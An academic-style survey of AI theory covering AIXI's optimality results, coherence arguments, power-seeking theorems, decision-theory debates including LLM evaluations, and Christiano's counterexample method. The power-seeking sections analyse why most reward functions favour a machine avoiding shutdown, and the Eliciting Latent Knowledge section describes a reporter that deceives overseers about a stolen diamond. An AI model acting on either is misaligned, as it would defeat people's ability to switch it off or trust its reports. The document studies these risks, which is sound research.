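For a system that only makes predictions, the choice of machine matters less. The system keeps receiving data whatever it predicts, and programs that predict badly drop out, so changing the machine changes the limit on wrong predictions by at most a constant. But the constant can be large, and the limit guarantees nothing if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the number of predictions the system will ever make.

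An agent's own actions may keep it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a computer could follow, and give a very high starting weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never rewards it again after it departs. If the agent never departs from the policy, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world. The likelihood ratio between the two worlds is then 1 at every step, so the agent's observations never reduce the weight of the punishing world relative to the normal one.

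For example, AIXI might give this punishing world a probability of 99%. If rewards run from 0 to 1, it then expects at most about 0.01 from departing from the policy. It will stick to the policy as long as it expects more than that from following it, even if some other policy would earn nearly 1. In a game of guessing the next bit in a sequence, it could stick to a policy that gets one bit in three right, although random guessing would get about half right.

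Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily machines can simulate each other, but found that the solution he sought does not exist.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy gets at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Pareto optimality doesn't make AIXI good at any particular job. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because agents that start with some knowledge of the Earth would do better on it.

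Leike and Hutter proved that if the environments include everything a computer could simulate, every policy is Pareto optimal, so the condition excludes nothing. Suppose policy B were better than policy A in this sense. At some point the two policies must respond differently to the same history. One of the possible environments produces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that makes A's choice and nothing to an agent that makes any other choice. B receives less reward than A in this environment, so it cannot be better in this sense. The argument works for any A, including a policy of doing nothing.

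Hutter's theorem is still correct, but it isn't evidence for AIXI, since every policy would pass the same test. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves a stronger result for passive prediction. If a predictor weights environments the way AIXI does, then by some measures of error, no predictor that makes different predictions can do at least as well in every environment.

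AIXI also has the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. This holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same universal Turing machine to define simplicity. If they use different ones, AIXI can score almost zero, and on some machines an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

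Some guarantees still hold if an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that, in a class of such environments, a Bayesian agent eventually acts as well as possible, provided that it looks further and further ahead. Whether the real world meets this condition is an empirical question. An agent that could wreck its own hardware, for example, would not always be able to recover.

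### What a failed approximation tells us

Suppose a researcher writes a program that approximates AIXI, and the program plays Pac-Man badly. This may be caused by the program's shortcuts, such as considering fewer hypotheses or looking fewer moves ahead. AIXI also has the highest expected reward by definition, under the weights it gives to hypotheses, so the program's poor results can't disprove this.

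Leike and Hutter prove that a computable policy can come as close as we like to AIXI's score. For example, if rewards after the first million steps hardly count, the policy could look up AIXI's actions for those steps in a table. But this doesn't help an experimenter, because there is no general method for working out the table's entries.

If the failures of approximations don't count against AIXI, their successes shouldn't count in its favour either. Either result would become informative about AIXI if someone proved how far that particular approximation could fall short of it. Meanwhile, experiments can test the descriptive claim that AI systems become more like AIXI as they improve. Systems that kept improving without becoming more like AIXI would be evidence against the claim.

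### The axioms of expected utility

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between gambles. It has four axioms. By completeness and transitivity, the agent can compare any two gambles and its preferences never run in a circle. The theorem also requires continuity and independence, for any gambles L, M and N:

- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
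- Independence: if L is better than M, then a chance of L is better than the same chance of M, when the alternative is N in both cases.

The independence axiom requires someone who prefers tea to coffee to also prefer an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

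This does not show that any real agent satisfies the axioms. The usual argument that a capable agent would satisfy them is that other agents could exploit it if it didn't. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It has an apple, and it will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader gives it a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then the apple for the banana and a cent. The agent has its apple back but has lost three cents, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

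In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah explains that arguments of this kind show that an agent is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. In this example, the agent could have kept its apple.

The agent loses money only if it meets such a trader, keeps the same preferences, and accepts each swap without thinking about the next one. An agent that saw where the swaps were leading could refuse. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that training would penalise such losses until only expected utility maximisers remained, although he assumes expected utility for his own theorems.

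### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can choose the function afterwards. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also sets out this objection. For the agent with the apple, we could assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it makes all three swaps, and 0 to every other history. Paying three cents to make the swaps would then maximise its utility. In the same way, a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function.

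Not every behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, but she argues that agents face a pressure toward such behavior, not a logical necessity. An agent that keeps paying for swaps that return it to where it started has a reason to change its preferences. The theorem can't establish how strong that pressure is or whether it acts on a system during training.

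Another reply is to restrict the utility function. If utility can depend only on the fruit and money that the agent ends up with, the theory rules out the cyclic preferences, because any function that fit them would have to give the apple a higher utility than itself. The table shows how often an agent that chose at random between every pair of options would satisfy transitivity.

| Options | Pairs to choose between | Chance of passing by luck | Evidence against random choice if the agent passes |
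|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 0.4 bits |
| 5 | 10 | 12% | 3.1 bits |
| 10 | 45 | 0.00001% | 23 bits |

The test is almost worthless with three options, but passing it with ten is very strong evidence that the agent isn't choosing at random. The test does not help us choose between two theories that both predict consistent answers. We would also need to check that a system's behaviour depends on outcomes in this restricted way, which experiments on language models' preferences only partly address.

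### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved their results for agents that choose the best policy for a given reward function, which is a rule that assigns a reward to each state of the environment. The toy machine that can switch itself off shows how the proof works:

```
start
 ├── switch off ──> outcome O
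 └── stay on
      ├── outcome A
      └── outcome B
```

Switching off is best in only two of the six possible orders of reward, those in which O has the highest reward. Swapping the rewards of O and A in these two cases gives the two in which A has the highest reward and the machine should stay on. It should also stay on in the remaining two, where B has the highest reward.

The general theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, and it compares the states where an agent could end up. Suppose one set of these final states contains a copy of another, as A and B together contain a copy of O, and both sets are suitably separate from the agent's other options. Then, whatever the rewards are, at least as many ways of distributing them favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

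In Pac-Man, being eaten by a ghost leads to one final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. In one toy environment, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the lower bound on the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from one half to three quarters. The paper also suggests that as few as one in a million reward functions might make dying immediately the best choice in Pac-Man.

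These results show that a machine can have a reason to seek power without having human-like instincts. The machine in the example has no instincts, but it has a reason to stay on because doing so gives it more outcomes to choose from.

### From reward functions to trained systems

The theorem counts reward functions but doesn't measure how likely developers are to choose each one. If developers have a 90% chance of choosing one of the two orders that favour switching off, the chance that the machine should stay on is only 10%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

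*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) proves its theorems for optimal policies, but notes that learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they are better than any human's. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats the two kinds of policy separately. A trained system may do things that earned reward during training without trying to maximise reward. For example, developers might reward a robot for keeping a floor clean, and it might learn to sweep whenever it sees dust. A policy that maximised the reward might involve stopping anyone from switching the robot off, but the habit of sweeping doesn't. Before applying the theorems to a trained system, a researcher therefore needs evidence about what training has produced.

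### Would an agent with random goals seek power?

Power could be useful to an agent that never tries to get it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that it is much harder to establish that agents will pursue power than that power would be useful to them, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

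Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He proves that in a single decision between two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. He finds that when one decision leads to another, there is a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, as when a machine stays on.

He argues that this isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to five rounds. It could take the safe option in any of the five rounds or never take it, so it has six possible plans. Five of these begin with Russian roulette. If the agent is equally likely to adopt each plan, it will probably risk its life in the first round.

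Gallow also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. He concludes that these biases only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to pursue something it wants. Calculating which option a random agent would prefer can't settle this dispute about what rationality requires.

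Tarsney finds more truth in the idea that agents seek power. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers every option that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's options in every direction, any agent that prefers at least one outcome to another will certainly choose it.

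Most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices without information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent can take either of two positions. The first lets it eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other two with a 50% chance each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 60% chance, leaving the other two with 20% each.

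| Utilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility of eliminating one | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is happy with most outcomes prefers the power to prevent the worst one, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the power to promote its favourite. With three outcomes, where the best has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the agent's preference switches when the utility of the middle outcome passes one third. We therefore need to know something about an agent's goals to say which position offers it more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour.

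The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney's results are therefore more informative about an AI system with a good chance of taking over the world than about one with many strong rivals, for which seeking power might take many resources and be dangerous. He does not claim that the goals of real systems are random. He also points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept anything the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings.

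### How mathematics eliminates theories

A theory that contradicts itself is false whatever the evidence. In 1902 the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the logician Gottlob Frege of a contradiction in Frege's system of logic. The system allowed a set of all the sets that don't contain themselves, and such a set would contain itself if and only if it didn't. Frege had to give up the system, but mathematicians kept much of it by restricting which sets could exist. A defender of a theory of intelligence could also escape a contradiction by dropping or weakening an assumption, but the weaker theory would be a new one and would need its own evidence.

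An impossibility result can eliminate theories that nobody has thought of yet, which is useful when a theory has many possible rivals. For example, suppose a world has two doors, one leading to constant reward and the other to a trap with no reward and no way out. In a second world, the doors are swapped. If an agent can't tell which world it is in before choosing, no policy can get the best possible result in both. We can therefore reject any theory of an agent that does as well as possible in every computable world, without examining how the agent works.

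We might demand only that the agent eventually acts as well as possible in whatever situation it has reached. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that no agent can do this in every computable environment. Some agents can meet a weaker version, which requires them to do well only on average over time, but AIXI doesn't. An agent that meets the weaker version has to explore a lot, including by taking actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet it by entering a trap, where no other action would do better. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that the condition is a good definition of success, and they leave open what the right definition is.

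Tarsney's result rules out theories in the same way. It shows, without any experiments, that no single number for power can predict agents' choices regardless of their goals. A researcher could avoid this result by assuming that some goals are more likely than others, but would then need evidence about the goals AI systems have.

Mathematicians can also show that a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice by changing that choice, keeping the rest of the theory the same, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Leike and Hutter did this by changing the machine that AIXI uses. Gallow raises a similar concern about formal studies of power-seeking, including the one by Turner and colleagues. Many of them assume that an agent cares about the final outcome but not about how it comes about. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize more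 computers, but studies that make this assumption leave out such preferences.

Showing that a conclusion depends on a choice doesn't prove the conclusion false, because there may be a good reason for the choice. Leike and Hutter still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a particular machine. Anyone who uses AIXI to predict how real systems will behave therefore has to explain why those systems would favour the hypotheses that are short on that machine.

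## Thought experiments and the search for counterexamples

A thought experiment is an imagined situation that someone uses to work out what a theory implies. If the implication is clearly wrong, the situation is a counterexample to the theory. Decision theorists rely heavily on this method because they can't test a normative theory by watching what people or machines choose.

### Newcomb's problem

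The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

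| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats each choice as evidence about what the predictor did:

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The theory therefore recommends taking one box. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice matter, and the choice can't affect what is already in box B. If p is the agent's probability that box B is full, the calculation is:

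one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

The two theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these sums, evidential decision theory recommends one box whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%. Some philosophers have dismissed the problem as science fiction, but *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that a predictor could be accurate enough by using ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories and characteristics.

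Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory. An agent following it asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the predictor accurately models the agent's procedure, a different output would mean a different prediction. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so functional decision theory recommends taking one.

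Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory in a case called the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. On the usual reading of evidential decision theory, a person who would enjoy smoking should still refrain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, because refraining can't remove a lesion. Functional decision theory also recommends smoking, because the lesion contains no model of the person's decision procedure.

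In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will rescue an agent from the desert only if she expects the agent to pay her $1,000 in the city. Once in the city, the agent has nothing more to gain by paying. An agent that foresees it will refuse can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it to die.

| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
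| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, on reaching the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

### Intuitions about cases

We can judge these theories by comparing their recommendations with our intuitions. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents new counterexamples to causal and evidential decision theory and argues that functional decision theory handles them correctly. This method assumes that a choice seems right to us because it is rational, not because of some incidental detail in the story.

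Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to doubt this assumption. Suppose Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see that both are full. The predictor filled box B only because she expected the agent to see this and still leave the $1,000 behind. Most people think the agent should take both boxes, yet many think the hitchhiker should pay the driver. The two cases have the same structure, since in each someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 because she expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards.

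Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people respond to how vividly each story describes the money or the danger, or to the moral duty to repay a rescuer. If the duty explains why people respond differently to the stories, their intuition about the driver may be about gratitude rather than rational choice. We could test this by replacing the driver with a machine that nobody could owe anything.

Neal keeps intuition as a standard but wants the cases to be more concrete. He hopes everyone will see that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is right once they know how a realistic predictor works. He also argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, under which the right kind of processing is enough for a mind, the simulation would be conscious and its experience would be just like the participant's.

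This changes what causal decision theory recommends. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you are the simulation, and you care how much the real participant receives. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If you are the real participant, taking both boxes gains you $1,000. The expected gain is $500,000 from taking one box and $500 from taking both, so you should take one. The usual story doesn't say whether you might be a simulation, so people who feel that one-boxing is right against a near-perfect predictor may not have found a counterexample to causal decision theory.

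### Average payoff

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory mainly by how much utility an agent achieves by following it. In Newcomb's problem, agents who take only one box usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand, so Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that recommends taking both must be missing something.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes a definition. Imagine a policy-maker who could make everyone follow a particular decision theory, perhaps through education, and compare the average payoffs that would result. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction if everyone followed causal instead of evidential decision theory.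 The causal agents all collect x, but lose the large sum more often:

average advantage of causal decision theory = x − zΔ

Causal decision theory wins if Δ is less than x/z, which is one thousandth with the usual sums.

| Increase in two-box predictions (Δ) | Theory with the higher average payoff | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Causal | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | Neither | $0 |
| 0.01 | Evidential | $9,000 |
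| 0.98 | Evidential | $979,000 |

If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, teaching people a different decision theory won't change her predictions, and Δ is 0. If she also studies eye movements or brain activity, which a person's decision theory might affect, Δ could be large. Sjölander's calculation assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box. Under his assumptions, functional decision theory gets the same score as evidential decision theory if it also makes everyone take one box.

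A causal decision theorist can accept every row of this table and still recommend taking both boxes. Before the predictor examines people, teaching them to take one box could make them rich, so the theorist may recommend it. The dispute is about what to do after the predictor has filled the boxes.

Simulations have the same limitation. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has the theories compete in a simulated population and argues that functional decision theory performs well. Such a simulation can show which agents do well under particular rules and against particular opponents, but someone has to choose both.

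### Resistance to exploitation

An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms of a coherence theorem can still be exploited by someone who can predict its choices. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 if it became public. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she threatens to publish only if she predicts that the agent will pay her $1,000 not to.

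Once the threat arrives, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying. A functional decision theorist refuses, and so rarely receives a threat. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens a refuser 0.09% of the time, refusing costs an average of $900, while an agent known to pay loses $1,000 every time. Refusing costs less on average as long as the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1%.

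Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks it is absurd for someone to refuse to pay when they already face the threat and will never meet a similar one. Functional decision theory would recommend refusing and accepting ruin even if paying cost only $1. Schwarz considers it irrelevant that people who refuse receive fewer threats, because this agent can no longer choose to avoid the threat. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

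He also suggests another way to build an agent that resists blackmail, which is to make it proud enough to prefer ruin to submission. Such an agent will refuse to pay even if it follows causal decision theory, and blackmailers will learn to leave it alone. Resistance to exploitation therefore depends partly on what an agent wants, and an engineer could achieve it without changing the agent's decision theory.

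Another example from Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't involve threats. Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin, which would give him a 50% chance of choosing the city where Death isn't. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a man who follows causal decision theory won't buy it. He treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he acts as if he already had at least an even chance of surviving. They call this wildly irrational. Schwarz replies to criticisms of this kind that he knows of no case in which causal decision theory, properly spelled out, gives a bad recommendation.

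### Which problems are fair

No decision theory can do best on every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Those agents would get rich, but that wouldn't show that alphabetical order is a good guide to action. Comparing decision theories by their payoffs therefore requires a rule for excluding unfair problems.

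Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares only how many boxes the agent takes, not how it decides. The problem would be unfair if the predictor scanned the agent's brain and punished it for following a certain decision theory. A post from June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory. A commenter objected that anyone can construct such a world for any theory, so the example counts against none of them.

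Schwarz points out that the word "depends" in the definition can be read in several ways. Causal decision theorists can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control. By their standard the problem is unfair, so two-boxers' smaller winnings are no evidence against causal decision theory. If an outcome is taken to depend on everything that the agent's behaviour is evidence about, evidential decision theory will often do best. Functional decision theory does well on a third reading, which Schwarz considers tailored to it.

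Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their definition of fairness is informal, and they describe a difficult case for it. Suppose someone punishes every agent who acts the same way as a copy of a particular functional decision theorist. That decision theorist always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is unfair to her, but they have no general method for turning it into an equally hard game for her rivals. Until someone defines fairness without assuming one of the theories, each side can exclude the problems it loses as unfair.

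### The bomb and other objections

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a case meant to refute the theory. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in Left that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she wrote a note saying that she predicted Right.

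According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because if your procedure's output were Left, the simulation would also have chosen Left, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. He thinks this recommendation violates the basic principle that an agent who is certain of the result of each option should take the one with the best result.

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on related theories, replied that we should evaluate a policy using the probabilities that held before the predictor acted. By that standard, someone who always takes Right pays $100 almost every time, while someone who always takes Left has only a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of meeting a bomb. Left is therefore the better policy unless avoiding the death is worth more than $10²⁶. MacAskill and Demski can disagree without either making an arithmetic error, because MacAskill evaluates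 the act after the agent has seen the bomb and Demski evaluates the policy before the predictor acts.

MacAskill objected that if people judged choices by their earlier probabilities, someone who had expected to prefer avocado would keep choosing it even after learning that they prefer hummus. Demski answered that a policy can depend on information. The best policy here is to choose whichever food you turn out to like, so the person would choose hummus.

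A commenter added that MacAskill's story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb in Left, you can take Left when it looks safe and Right when you see a bomb. The predictor predicted only what you would do when Left looks safe, so with this policy you never burn, and you pay the $100 fee only if the predictor makes a mistake. The theory recommends taking Left and burning to death only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

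MacAskill raises another problem, which doesn't depend on such strange cases. A predictor might know only that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people both. She would not be running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading, functional decision theory would recommend taking both boxes. If so, it may recommend two-boxing against the kind of statistical predictor that Neal thinks someone could build. Demski suggested that the theory's defenders could accept this result. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

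He also doubts that there is a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. His example is a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and none where ours prints one. The machines give opposite answers if the sign means what it means to us, but the same answers in different notation if its meaning is reversed. Functional decision theory might recommend one box or two depending on which interpretation we choose. Demski replied that other theories face versions of this difficulty, for example when an agent is a computer program that can prove facts about its own actions.

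Schwarz makes a similar objection to the theory's foundations. To compare options, an agent has to suppose that its decision procedure gives an output it does not in fact give. Since the procedure is a mathematical function, this is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody has a satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, though they point out that mathematicians reason about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible. Without such an account, it can be unclear what the theory recommends, which makes the theory harder to refute or support.

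### What philosophers and language models choose

Neal observes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus on Newcomb's problem. In the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020, two-boxing was more popular than one-boxing, but neither had a majority. A majority would be evidence for a view only to the extent that philosophers are more likely to reach that view when it is correct. They could also agree because they share a teacher, a favourite example or a misleading intuition.

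Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models. Some questions have undisputed answers and test whether a model can reason about such problems. Others ask for the model's view on points that decision theorists dispute. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oesterheld's team found more capable models leaning towards evidential decision theory, and that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

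Kundu and colleagues' own experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each of nine models how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. The models divided much as philosophers do. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, while GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often treating the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence.

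We can't settle the philosophical dispute by counting either group's answers. Models learn from human writing, so they may repeat whichever arguments are common or well expressed in it. Developers could also train a model to choose two boxes, which would change its answers without changing which choice is rational. The association with capability would be better evidence if someone showed that the models had produced a new argument or identified a mistake in an old one. We could then examine the argument itself, regardless of which model produced it.

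### Christiano's counterexample method

Thought experiments can also test proposed ways of making AI systems safe. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described his approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes an algorithm for training an AI system, then looks for any coherent story in which the trained system turns against the people it should serve. If he finds one, he revises or drops the algorithm, even if the story doesn't describe the most likely outcome.

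Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used this method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Their main example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, called the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show if the system carries out a particular plan, and people prefer plans after which the diamond still appears to be there. But a thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing its picture in front of the camera. The predictor might represent the theft internally even though the video looks normal. The aim is to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions using the information represented in the predictor.

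A simple proposal is to train the reporter on cases in which people are sure of the answer and reward it for being right. The counterexample is a reporter that learns to give the answer a person would give after watching the video. People were right in all the training cases, so this reporter earns the full reward. It then reports that the diamond is safe when the camera shows only a picture of it. An honest reporter would have given the same answers during training, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, no matter how many of these cases the developers use.

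One revision of the proposal penalises complicated reporters, in the hope that reporting what the system knows is simpler than imitating a person. Christiano and his co-authors then look for a story in which this fails too. The system might represent the world so differently from us that translating its knowledge is more complicated than imitating a person. The penalty would then favour the reporter that imitates a person.

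This method can find flaws before anyone has trained a system, and each counterexample gives the next proposal a specific problem to solve. But it can also lead researchers to reject useful ideas. If a proposal works in 90% of the situations that developers might face, a counterexample from the other 10% shows that it offers no guarantee, but it may still be useful. Two such proposals could be useful together. If developers trusted the vault only when two reporters agreed that the diamond was safe, and the reporters failed independently, both would fail only 1% of the time. If the same alien way of representing the world caused both failures, they would still fail together 10% of the time.

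Christiano's strictness makes more sense when an AI system is searching for plans that look good. If one plan in a million fools the reporter, a system that picks at random will almost never choose such a plan, but a system that considers ten million will find about ten, and these might look better than the plans that don't fool the reporter. A reasonable compromise is to keep the proposal, write down the condition under which it fails, and look for evidence about whether real systems meet that condition. Finding no counterexample is weaker evidence, since the people looking may have lacked imagination.

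### Evidence or a reason to look for it

A forum post, *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), argues that a thought experiment should never make us more confident in a claim. The author thinks a thought experiment can reveal that we are confused, and that we should then run a real experiment or look up existing data. Even Einstein's thought experiments only introduced his theory, and observations showed that he was right. The author compares AI risk with the risk from asteroids, which researchers studied by building telescopes, collecting meteorites and firing projectiles.

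One commenter replied that choosing a hypothesis to test already involves judging it more likely than the many alternatives. Unless people pick hypotheses at random, some of their thinking must change these probabilities before any experiment. The author answered that such thinking only makes our beliefs consistent with evidence we already have. Another commenter warned that a strong preference for experiments could lead researchers to study whatever is easy to test and neglect more important questions.

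Part of this dispute is about what "evidence" means. A thought experiment supplies no new observation of the world, so an agent that already knew everything its beliefs implied would learn nothing from one. People can learn from thought experiments because they don't know everything their beliefs imply. Galileo asked what would happen if heavier objects always fell faster and someone tied a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more, so it should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone. Someone who believed that heavier objects always fall faster would be right to doubt it after noticing this contradiction, even without dropping any stones. They would still need measurements to find out how fast stones fall.

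The objection is stronger against thought experiments that depend on a guess about the world. The story of the dishonest reporter proves that high marks in training don't guarantee honesty, but it isn't evidence of how often training produces such reporters. Becoming more confident that they are common just because the story is vivid would be the mistake that the post describes.

For normative theories, it is less clear what experiment should follow a thought experiment. Researchers could describe Newcomb's problem in a hundred ways and test which details change people's answers. We would have reason to distrust the answers if they changed with the colour of the boxes. But stable answers might only mean that people make the same mistake every time, and inventing more cases doesn't remove this problem if every case draws on the same intuition.

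## Simplicity, lack of rivals and the historical record

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. We can use this preference, known as Occam's razor, to choose between theories without new observations, but only if we have a way to measure simplicity.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

One measure is description length, the number of bits it takes to write down a theory and then use it to reproduce the data:

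total length = length of the theory + length of the data, given the theory

For example, suppose a machine makes 100 choices between two options. Listing them takes 100 bits. A simple rule that takes 30 bits to write down predicts 95 of them. There are about 75 million ways to pick five exceptions out of 100, so identifying the exceptions takes another 26 bits, which brings the total to 56. A complicated rule takes 70 bits and predicts every choice. The simple rule gives the shorter description even though it makes mistakes.

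If the machine makes 1,000 choices and the simple rule still fails for one in 20, identifying the 50 exceptions takes about 282 bits. The simple rule's total rises to 312 bits while the complicated rule's stays at 70, so the complicated rule is now much better.

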